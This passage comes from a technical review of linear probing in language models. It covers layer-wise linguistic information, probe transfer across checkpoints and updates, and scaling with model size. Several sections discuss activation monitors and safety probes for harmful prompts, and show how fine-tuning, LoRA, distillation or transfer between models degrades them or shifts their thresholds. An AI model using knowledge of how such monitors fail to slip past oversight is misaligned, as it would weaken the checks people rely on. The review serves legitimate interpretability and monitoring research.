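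However, a probe that weighted all 13 of BERT's vectors for a token equally, numbered 0 to 12, would also have a stable centre of gravity, at 6. The full layer weights show that the probes for part of speech, dependencies, semantic tags, named entities and coreference end up drawing on a wide range of layers. Their centres near the middle may therefore partly mean that the information is available in almost every layer. Topic moves towards the bottom layers and sentiment towards the top, which is more informative because equal weights could not produce these shifts.

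No comparable curve exists for Pythia. The probes in the PolyPythias study also learn layer weights, but van der Wal and colleagues report only macro-F1, codelength and subspace angles.

### Where a score peaks and where information first appears

Once a layer has computed a property, later layers can simply pass it on. The layer with the best probe score may then come well after the layer that did the work. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, adapt conditional probing to measure the gain at each layer. They train one probe on layer $i-1$ alone and another on layers $i-1$ and $i$ together, and subtract the accuracies:

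$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(l_{i-1}).$$

They applied this to seven BERT models, each trained on one language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. For part of speech, they divided the words into those with their usual tag and those with a less common one, such as "can" as a noun. The second group should need more context, so they expected its part-of-speech information to emerge in deeper layers.

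Ordinary accuracy supports this expectation, peaking on average at layer 3.6 for usual tags and layer 6.1 for unusual ones. But the order reverses for the largest single gain, which comes at layer 2.1 for usual tags and layer 1.3 for unusual ones. In both groups, the first three layers contribute about 76% of the total gain. Most of the contextual information therefore appears almost as soon as the model can combine words, and later layers add relatively little.

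The positions also vary widely between models. For unusual tags, accuracy peaks at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the orderings are not robust and question how general such probing results are. Their findings are compatible with the agreement between BERT seeds, because their seven models differ in language, training text and tokenizer, while the five MultiBERTs seeds share all three. The depth at which a property is found may be reproducible within one training setup but differ between setups.

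### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) looked for layer patterns in a much wider range of models, from BERT to Llama 3 8B, and in six languages. Li and Subramani trained a separate probe on each layer to predict either a word's lemma or its inflection. "Walk" and "walked" share a lemma, or dictionary form, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their linear probes on English text, from the starting vectors (0% depth) to the last layer (100%).

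| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Lemma | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Lemma | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Inflection | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Lemma | 83.2 | 88.3 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Inflection | 89.7 | 97.0 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |

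Inflection is readable at every depth in all the English models, with accuracies of about 90 to 98%. Lemmas become harder to read in deeper layers, a pattern Li and Subramani describe as common to all the architectures. The decline is steady in BERT and Pythia but not in OLMo 2, where accuracy rises, drops in the middle layers and partly recovers. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also recover after a low point.

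Post-training barely changes these profiles. The study compares six models before and after instruction tuning. At the five depths shown above, the two versions of each model differ by at most 5.5 percentage points in lemma accuracy on English text, and by at most 0.6 points for OLMo 2.

Lemma accuracy mostly reflects how easily a probe can identify the word. In nearly all cases, the spelling alone determines the lemma, and at depth 0 the vector contains only the token's identity. The control task confirms this, since lemma accuracy on BERT's starting vectors is only 9 points higher than accuracy on random labels. For inflection, the difference is 35 points and grows to 61 at the last layer. Deeper layers lose mainly the identity of the individual word, as Hewitt and colleagues also found with conditional probing in RoBERTa.

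Li and Subramani also applied their probes to checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, which are far larger than any model with published subspace angles. The Pythia checkpoints run from step 1 to step 111,000, and the OLMo 2 checkpoints run from step 5,000 to step 734,000 out of 928,000. In both models, inflection accuracy stays high and flat, while lemma accuracy falls as training proceeds.

The researchers suggest that a model's representations shift away from surface word identity during training. Word identity is easy to extract at the start partly because each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and an untrained layer adds little that would obscure the original word. As the layers learn, they add more information about context and upcoming words, and the current word becomes harder to identify with a linear probe.

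The flat inflection curve needs similar caution, because a probe that scores well at step 1 is probably memorising word forms, as with untrained BERT. The real evidence of learning is selectivity, which is clearly higher for inflection at late checkpoints than at early ones. Li and Subramani also conclude that inflection occupies subspaces that stabilise early in training. But their checkpoint analysis measures accuracy and selectivity in each layer, not the directions that the probes use, so the subspaces could rotate by 20 degrees or more between checkpoints without changing these results.

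### Local geometry in Pythia and Apertus

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) studies intrinsic dimensionality instead of training a probe for any linguistic label. Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the vectors around a given point vary. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimensionality of two, even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space.

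The researchers represent each text excerpt by the vector of its last token. They find its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts and estimate how many directions this neighbourhood spreads into. In Pythia 6.9B, the average estimate is 38 at layer 2, 108 at layer 16 and 77 at layer 31. At layer 16, the estimate is 44 for a sentence about plasma levels of two antibiotics and 199 for a chatty one about rediscovering a love for bismuth.

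The researchers then tried to predict each excerpt's score from 46 properties of the text, such as its length, its share of nouns and the frequency of its words. In Pythia, Qwen2.5 7B and Apertus, an open 8B model, the predictions work best at the middle layer, where $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that they explain, is between 0.44 and 0.55. Length matters most at the early layer. The proportion of common nouns and word length become more important at the middle layer, and proper nouns, subjects and verbs are prominent at the late layer. Removing the word-frequency measures makes almost no difference.

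Five Pythia checkpoints show when this arrangement emerges:

| Pythia step | $R^2$ at layer 2 | $R^2$ at layer 16 | $R^2$ at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 8,000 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 21,000 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 55,000 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 143,000 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The advantage of the middle layer appears between steps 512 and 8,000, which covers most of the period when the probe scores of smaller Pythia models change steeply. The most predictive properties continue to change after that. At step 8,000, the number of sentences in the excerpt is by far the best predictor at the middle and late layers, but it drops out of the top five by step 21,000. The late layer also becomes less predictable over the rest of training.

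In Apertus, the results hardly change across seven checkpoints from 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens. $R^2$ at the middle layer stays between 0.41 and 0.45. The share of common nouns is the best predictor there at every checkpoint, and the share of proper nouns is the best predictor at the late layer. $R^2$ varies more at the early layer, from 0.25 to 0.42. The first of these checkpoints comes after more than two thirds as much text as Pythia's whole training run uses, so the Apertus results don't show how this pattern formed.

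The subspaces can keep moving despite this steadiness, because intrinsic dimensionality depends only on the distances between points, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those distances unchanged. The measure also covers less than a probe does. The excerpts end at a full stop, so the last token's vector usually belongs to a punctuation mark. The result therefore describes how the model summarises a passage at that point, not where it encodes the grammatical class of a particular noun. Domenichelli and colleagues add that the linguistic properties correlate with topic and genre, and that their controls only partly separate them. A neighbourhood of technical abstracts may have a low dimensionality because of its subject matter, and its high share of nouns may only reflect that kind of text.

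## Whether a probe trained on one checkpoint works on another

The basic test is to train a probe on one checkpoint, freeze it, and compare its accuracy on a later checkpoint with that of a probe refitted there. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with OLMo 3 7B during post-training, using checkpoints from reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for its code. Each prompt lists several names, each with a task, then adds distracting text and asks for the task paired with one of the names. The probe has to identify that task from the model's vector at the last token. Its accuracy was 0.864 on the starting model. On the last checkpoint, the frozen probe's accuracy was 0.714 and the refitted probe's was 0.792.

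### What the gap shows

At the last checkpoint, the refitted probe scores 0.078 higher than the frozen one, so the vectors still contain usable information that the old weights miss. This doesn't show that rotation caused 0.078 of the frozen probe's drop in score and that lost information caused the other 0.072.

A shift or an uneven stretch can open the same gap between the frozen and refitted probes' scores as a rotation, as the two-dimensional example with nouns showed. Losing information can also open this gap. Suppose the model stores a property in two places and the frozen probe uses only one of them. If training erases that copy, the frozen probe fails, while a refitted probe uses the other copy and scores as well as before.

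The drop in the refitted probe's accuracy is an equally poor measure of lost information. A linear probe also does worse if the model starts to encode the property nonlinearly, and anything new the model learns between A and B can hide part of a loss. The drop itself is also uncertain here, because Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in refitted accuracy in a separate analysis of the same kind of training.

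Whether a probe appears to work on another checkpoint also depends on the metric. Most of the studies below use AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe reaches 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. When all the nouns shifted by 3, the frozen probe's accuracy fell to 50%, but its AUC would have stayed at 1. A frozen probe with a stable AUC may therefore still need a new threshold.

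### Drift that an affine map can repair

In one test by Dingeto, frozen probes were close to chance after 1,500 further training steps for all three seeds, even though the models still contained the information. The paper doesn't name the models in this test, but the seed counts match those of its small eight-layer models, which Dingeto trained from scratch on stories built from templates.

The repair requires no labels. Dingeto ran the same texts through both models, which gave about 7,000 pairs of vectors, and fitted an affine map from the new vectors to the old ones. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant vector $c$. The fit minimises

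$$\sum_i \lVert M x_i^B + c - x_i^A \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are the vectors for the same token at the two checkpoints. The frozen probe then receives $Mx^B + c$ in place of $x^B$.

In two dimensions, three tokens are enough to find the map. Suppose that their old vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that their new ones are (4, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 0). Calling the new coordinates $u$ and $v$, the only affine map that sends all three back to their old positions is

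$$(u, v) \mapsto (v/3,\; 4 - u).$$

The map reverses a 90-degree turn, a threefold stretch and a shift. In this example, a frozen probe calls a noun plural if its two coordinates add up to more than 0. The table shows that sum for four nouns that were not used to fit the map.

| Noun | Old vector | Sum at A | New vector | Sum at B, no repair | Turn and shift undone | Full affine repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
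| cat | (−1, 0) | −1 | (4, −3) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| dog | (1, −2) | −1 | (6, 3) | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| cats | (1, 0) | 1 | (4, 3) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| dogs | (−1, 2) | 1 | (2, −3) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | | 4 of 4 | | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Undoing the turn and the shift isn't enough, because the stretch has changed how much each coordinate contributes to the sum.

In Dingeto's experiment, the affine map restored the probes in all nine cases, which included other seeds and later checkpoints. Maps limited to adjusting one or four directions recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required adjusting between 16 and 64 directions, so the drift was spread over much of the space.

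If the repaired probe works, the property must still be linearly decodable at B, because the repaired probe is itself a linear probe on the new vectors. In the example, it classifies a noun as plural if $v/3 + 4 - u$ is above 0. A failed repair doesn't show that the information was lost, since the map may have been a poor fit.

Dingeto also produced a case that no such map could repair, because most of the linear information itself was lost. He first trained Pythia 160M with an extra objective that let a probe tell whether each of 64 chosen words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. He then continued training without that objective and refitted the probes along the way. Their AUC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 for a model that had never had the extra objective. Grammatical properties are probably safer from this kind of loss, because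 they help with the ordinary training objective.

### Fine-tuning and quantization

Developers often update a finished model without changing the probe that monitors it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how updates to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B affect frozen probes. The updates included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the weight matrices; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The study covered 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe.

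Probe AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 2% of the quantization cases, 43% of the LoRA cases and 54% of the QLoRA cases. The low rate for quantization is expected, since quantization is designed to preserve what each layer computes. Refitting the probes after the update recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases checked, so most of the information was still there.

The properties differed widely. The last column of the table converts Duan's median AUCs into d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in units of the scores' spread. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. The conversion is approximate because it starts from medians.

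| Property of the prompt | Median AUC before | Median change | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Approximate share of d′ lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 32% |
| Harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Unsafe rather than only alarming | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

The properties with the lowest initial AUC are also the most fragile, partly because AUC is compressed near 1. A probe that starts at 0.993 can lose a fifth of its d′ and still score 0.975, while the same proportional loss takes a probe from 0.848 to 0.794, which counts as a large drop. On the d′ scale, the middle two properties are about equally fragile, and only personal data is clearly more fragile than the rest. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may displace such a narrow property more easily, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions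 also retrained the models on how to handle personal data.

Duan tried label-free realignment on a smaller set of 216 cases. It repaired all 111 that needed it, by a lenient criterion that required a probe only to recover half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. The detailed results are more convincing, with probes for personal data returning to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on wrongly paired vectors made the probes worse, so the repair depends on pairing vectors from the same text.

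### From a base model to an assistant

Laubrock trained probes to tell human from AI text and moved them in both directions between six base models and their post-trained versions. How well the probes transferred depended on where in the prompt they were applied. On vectors averaged over the text being judged, they lost at most 0.15 in sensitivity (d′) on average at any depth. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

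At the text positions, most probes for textbook summaries and newspaper articles already had the highest d′ that the sample size allowed, so a moderate loss would not have shown. The short chat messages are a better test, and the largest loss on them was 0.16. But authorship is partly a matter of word choice, and a probe on the average starting vector, before any layer had processed the text, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. The probes may therefore transfer well because post-training barely changes the word vectors, in which case the result would be little evidence about properties that depend on context.

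Laubrock also rescaled each checkpoint's vectors using their own mean and spread before applying the probe. This removes shifts and changes of scale in individual coordinates, so his probes had an advantage over strictly frozen ones.

### Probes that survive a rotation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the probes to two successors of each base model, a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model.

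For each model, Tsatsos also calculated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction turned by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts that were not in the probes' training data, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A 30-degree turn in the direction that separates two classes should weaken a frozen probe only slightly. If the classes form equally wide round clouds and nothing else changes, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation after a turn of angle $\theta$. At 30 degrees that share is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The frozen probes on the distilled models kept 88 to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe achieved, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles.

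This is probably because a probe detects movement only in the direction of its weights. Suppose the difference between the class averages is (1, 0) and the probe uses only the first coordinate. If training changes the difference to (1, 0.58), its direction turns by 30 degrees, but the classes remain as far apart on the first coordinate as before. The successor models also separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better than their base models did, which made up for some of the loss.

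The threshold was less stable than the AUC, which barely changed. With their original thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in the second set when run on the base models, and 38 to 68% when run on the distilled ones. This increase would matter to anyone using the frozen probes as a filter.

### Why the results differ

The amount of training is only part of the explanation. Dingeto's small models may still have been changing quickly, which would help explain why their probes failed so fast. But distillation from DeepSeek-R1 used 800,000 training examples, a far heavier intervention than a LoRA update, and Tsatsos's probes still worked afterward. Conversely, the accuracy of Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe fell by 0.150 during reinforcement learning, although Tsatsos found in a preliminary comparison that reinforcement learning had hardly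 moved the vectors (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). The frozen probe had to choose among 25 tasks, and small movements can matter more when a probe has many classes.

Duan and Tsatsos largely agree on the property they both tested. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's main test, and had a large drop in only 8% of cases. Duan's high overall failure rate, which seems to conflict with Tsatsos's results, comes mainly from other properties.

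Token position probably explains some of the rest. Duan probed the final token of a chat-format prompt, where the model is about to answer, and Laubrock found the largest losses at that kind of position. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Duan also probed the model's own response in 12 cases, and those probes lost more AUC than the corresponding prompt probes (0.082 against 0.030). But these studies differ in several ways at once, and nobody has varied position, property and amount of training in a single experiment.

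### Transfer between different models

Independently trained models, like runs with different seeds, don't share a coordinate system. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary frozen probes performed at chance when transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, even though the two models' vectors have the same length. To make the representations comparable, they described each text by its angular distances to several hundred fixed anchor texts. Frozen probes trained on these distances kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUC in each group of tasks. Some transfers still failed, including a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem. It was near chance on GPT-OSS 20B (0.52), although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

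A probe can also be transferred by mapping one model's vectors onto the other's, but a map that fits more closely can make the probe perform worse. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted maps between six models using 600 neutral sentences. More flexible maps fitted those sentences better than a plain rotation, but probes transferred through them less well, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88 for the rotation. A flexible map reduces its error by shrinking directions that vary little in neutral text, including some that probes depend on, whereas a rotation preserves all lengths. Dingeto found the reverse, with a rotation recovering only half of the loss. However, he appears to have fitted his maps on the same kind of text that he tested the probes on, where the directions the probes depend on would have varied enough for a flexible map to preserve them.

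### The missing test for grammar

None of the properties in these studies is grammatical, and most of the model updates came after pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2, but they refitted their probes. A brief search found no study that applies a frozen probe for syntax or morphology across pretraining checkpoints.

The public checkpoints are enough to test whether a probe trained on one checkpoint works on another. Researchers could train part-of-speech probes on one layer of Pythia 410M at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 64,000, and at the final step, 143,000. Applying each of these eight probes to all eight checkpoints would give 64 scores, including eight for probes tested on the checkpoint they were trained on. Training several probes per checkpoint would show how much the scores vary by chance. Testing on words the probe never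 saw in training would show whether it had learned a grammatical category or only memorised word vectors.

If a probe fails on another checkpoint, researchers could help explain why by scoring it again after each of three corrections: removing only the shift, also undoing the rotation, and applying a full affine correction. They could fit all three on unlabelled text from the same source as the test sentences. If the probe still scored lower after the full correction than one refitted on the new checkpoint, the change would have to be more complicated, such as the loss of one of two copies of the information.

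The earlier estimate from Pythia's subspace angles suggests that the subspace rotates about 63 degrees in total between step 13,000 and the end of training, if the individual rotations are independent. By the cosine rule, a frozen probe's AUC would then fall from 0.98 to about 0.82 over that period. Tsatsos's probes did better than this rule predicts, so the real drop in AUC could be smaller.

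## What changes with model size

Researchers make three separate claims about linguistic information in small and large models: that probes score higher on larger models, that the scores follow curves of the same shape during training whatever the model's size, and, most boldly, that models of every size encode the information in the same way. Van der Wal and colleagues have good evidence for higher scores and some evidence for similar curves in Pythia models from 14M to 410M parameters. Their data provide little evidence about whether the encodings match across sizes, because they measure subspace angles only between checkpoints of the same model.

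### Scores and ease of extraction in Pythia

Macro-F1 rises with model size on both grammatical tasks, such as part of speech, and semantic ones, such as named entities. Codelength ratios, which measure how easily the information can be extracted, follow a less uniform pattern. By the end of training, they are similar at all five sizes for part of speech, dependencies and coreference, but on semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment they are 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the 160M and 410M models than in the three smaller ones.

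Models with equal ratios can have different codelengths, because each ratio uses that model's own untrained version as its baseline. Suppose the part-of-speech labels take 20,000 bits with the untrained 14M model and 16,000 bits with the untrained 410M model. If training reduces each codelength to 40% of its starting value, the 14M model ends at 8,000 bits and the 410M model at 6,400. This may explain how F1 for syntax can improve with size while the ratio hardly changes.

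### What a correlation of 0.99 can hide

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the stability of representations in smaller models is "strongly indicative" of their stability in larger ones. As evidence, they combine each metric's values for all seven tasks and all checkpoints into one list per model size, then correlate the lists for each pair of sizes. The average correlation is 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle.

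Correlation across checkpoints does not measure whether one model scores higher than another. If F1 at four checkpoints is 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72 in a small model and 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.87 in a large one, the correlation is exactly 1. Using the small model's scores to predict the large model's would still give values 0.15 too low at every checkpoint.

Pooling the tasks can also raise the correlation, because some tasks are easier than others at every size. In this invented example, the small model improves on both tasks while the large one gets worse:

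| | Small model | Large model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, three checkpoints | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 | −1 |
| Sentiment, three checkpoints | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.40 | −1 |
| Both tasks pooled | All six values | All six values | 0.99 |

The pooled correlation is high only because both models do better on part of speech than on sentiment. The real curves are far more alike than these because they all rise steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. That shared rise dominates the correlation, so smaller differences later in training barely affect it. For the subspace angle, all sizes share the same warm-up and uneven checkpoint spacing, which could account for much of the 0.94.

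The researchers' printed formula for averaging correlations between model sizes covers all 25 ordered pairs of the five sizes, including each size paired with itself. Each of those self-pairs has a correlation of 1, which becomes infinite under the Fisher transformation that the formula applies before averaging. The researchers must have left these pairs out or capped their values, and capping would raise the averages. Separate correlations for each task, calculated only on checkpoints after step 10,000, would be more informative.

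### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

A harder test is to predict a larger model's score before measuring it. Wu and Wei (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, using probes for properties that matter to safety monitoring. One task is to separate true statements from false ones that differ only in the answer. Truth isn't a linguistic property, but the method would work equally well for one.

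They trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters and defined the error $E$ as 1 minus the AUC. With a million labelled examples, the error on the true-or-false task falls as a power of the model's size $N$ in billions of parameters:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}.$$

Each doubling of model size multiplies the probe's error by 0.86. The measured error falls from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. Probes also need fewer labels on larger models. A probe needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error on the 0.5B model, but only 240 on the 72B model.

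When Wu and Wei fitted such curves to the smaller models of a family, they predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and to within 0.05 in 97%. These predictions are useful, though 0.02 is more than a third of the 72B model's total error. The curves also differ between families. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. If linguistic probes behave similarly, results from small Pythia models could help predict results from larger ones but would not reliably predict how fast another family improves with size.

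Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to weight statistics from the checkpoints of one small model size, then used it to sort the 410M checkpoints into states. The number of checkpoints in each state explained 96 to 97% of the variance in final accuracy among the ten 410M runs when the small size was 31M, 70M or 160M, but only 18% when it was 14M. This was only partly a forecast, because they fitted the step from states to accuracy on the 410M runs themselves. Two of those ten runs had failed, so the high percentages may mainly mean that the states separate the failed runs from the rest.

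### Late decline in small models

Small Pythia models are a particularly poor guide to how larger ones behave at the end of training, because the small models get worse and the larger ones don't. Researchers call this decline saturation. It also appears in probing results, in the macro-F1 of the smallest models and in the last-layer declines that Gjinika and colleagues found late in training.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia 160M's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at the final one. They attribute the decline to the model's width, which is the length $d$ of its vectors. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its last vector by an output matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores can vary in at most $d$ independent ways across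 contexts. If real text requires more, no choice of weights gets all the probabilities right. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

To find out when the limit matters, Godey and colleagues froze several larger models and trained new output matrices that were limited to a set number of independent directions. Predictions became noticeably worse below about 1,000 directions, regardless of model size. That threshold falls between the widths of Pythia 160M (768) and Pythia 410M (1,024). It doesn't separate the two models perfectly, because the 410M model's loss on its training text also rose somewhat toward the end of training.

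As small models' performance declines during training, the vectors in their last layer abruptly begin to point in similar directions. This change alone doesn't destroy linguistic information. For example, if training moves singular nouns from (−1, 0) to (−1, 10) and plural nouns from (1, 0) to (1, 10), the cosine similarity between the two vectors rises from −1 to 0.98, but the first coordinate still separates them perfectly.

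More recent experiments cast doubt on width as the cause of the late rise in loss. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a 14M OLMo model to match Pythia 14M. The only architectural difference was that the OLMo model ran each layer's attention and feed-forward parts in sequence, while Pythia runs them in parallel. The OLMo model's loss did not rise late in training, although its vectors had just as few dimensions. In another version, trained on less text and with smaller batches, the output matrix became concentrated in far fewer directions, and the loss still did not rise.

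A small width is therefore not enough to cause saturation, nor is an output matrix that uses few directions. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel layout is the cause but leave the question open. For now, the late drop in probe scores is best treated as specific to small Pythia models, since other models of the same size may not show it.

### Grammaticality in 25 models

The widest comparison of model sizes for a grammatical property is in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026). Li and Kim tested whether a probe can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 finished models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Llama 3, OLMo and Qwen3 families, ranging in size from Pythia 14M to Qwen3 14B.

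Their mass-mean probe is simpler than the linear probes in the checkpoint studies. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences and subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}.$$

Each sentence's vector $x$ comes from the last layer at the final punctuation mark. After the vectors are centred, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if $\theta^\top x$ is above 0. For example, if $\theta$ is (2, 4), a sentence with centred vector (3, −1) scores 6 − 4 = 2 and counts as grammatical.

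Li and Kim fitted the probe on 1,600 sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 minimal-pair datasets, each covering one type of grammatical contrast. They repeated this 100 times with different samples. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if its average accuracy was significantly higher, and at least 5 percentage points higher, than that of probes fitted on shuffled labels.

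The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia 14M (9 of 67) and on 94.0% for Qwen3 14B (63 of 67). For every other model, it succeeded on at least 27 datasets. Counting successes exaggerates the effect of size, since a rise in accuracy from 54% to 56% can turn a failure into a success. Accuracy is modest even for the best models. In a later experiment, English probes averaged about 67% across the five models with the strongest results, where guessing would give 50%.

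#### Probes and probabilities

Li and Kim also compared the probe with the usual minimal-pair test, which uses the model's probabilities. For a fair comparison, they checked which sentence in each pair the probe scored higher. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. The probe's advantage has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size.

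The probabilities of small models reflect grammatical distinctions that the probe misses. Probe scores must therefore grow with model size partly because the information becomes easier to read along a single direction, and only partly because the models' grammar improves.

Since grammatical sentences are usually more probable, the probe might only be detecting probability. To rule this out, Li and Kim fitted it on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that tracked probability would then learn to give the wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and except in the smallest models, the probe still succeeded in nearly all the cases where it had before.

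Similar checks covered plausibility, truth and other properties that affect how acceptable a sentence sounds. Grammar probes worked on only 11% of these other datasets, compared with 56% of transfers between grammar datasets. Removing the directions for the other properties from $\theta$ made almost no difference on average, though performance again fell most in small models. This makes model sizes harder to compare, because a probe's success in a small model is more likely to depend on something other than grammar.

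#### The last layer

Li and Kim used only the last layer, where the vectors of small Pythia models degenerate late in training. Saturation may therefore partly explain Pythia 14M's very low score. Centring removes any shift that all the vectors share, but a mass-mean probe cannot discount directions in which the vectors vary greatly for reasons unrelated to grammar. Testing an earlier checkpoint of Pythia 14M, or its middle layers, would show how much saturation affects the score.

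In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate 50,000 ordinary English sentences from copies with randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They chose the best layer for each model, generally a middle one, and then tested the probes on grammaticality in six other languages. The larger model of each pair usually did better. Llama's 8B model beat its 1B model in five languages, and Gemma 2 9B beat Gemma 2 2B in all six. On Swedish, AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.74 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.83 in Gemma. The benefit of size is therefore not limited to the last layer, though larger models may also have learned more from the non-English text in their training data.

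### Uneven gains

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz et al., 2024) probed the last layer of 59 models on 208 datasets. Among the Pythia models, results for morphology and syntax jumped once models exceeded 0.5B parameters and then improved slowly, while results for semantics, reasoning and discourse improved more steadily with size.

The jump may come from the measure, winning rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. If most models score between 0.80 and 0.82 on a task, a model that improves from 0.79 to 0.83 goes from losing nearly every comparison to winning nearly every one. Waldis and colleagues also found that larger size did not make up for differences in architecture. On the most common words, Llama 2 with 70B parameters was less accurate for part of speech than BERT with 110M, probably because BERT can use the words that follow the one being classified.

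Size also seems to matter less for language than for facts. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), model size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge scores but only about half of the variance in linguistic competence scores. Linguistic scores rose half as steeply as factual scores with the logarithm of size.

For some properties, the largest model isn't the best. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used probes to predict language learners' proficiency from nine collections of essays in seven languages. Their models included three versions of Qwen3 that turn a text into a single vector. The table gives their agreement scores, averaged over five types of probe. The score is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

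| Qwen3 model | Familiar collections, best layer | Familiar collections, all layers | Unseen collection, best layer | Unseen collection, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.684 | 0.626 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| 4B | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| 8B | 0.712 | 0.643 | 0.453 | 0.352 |

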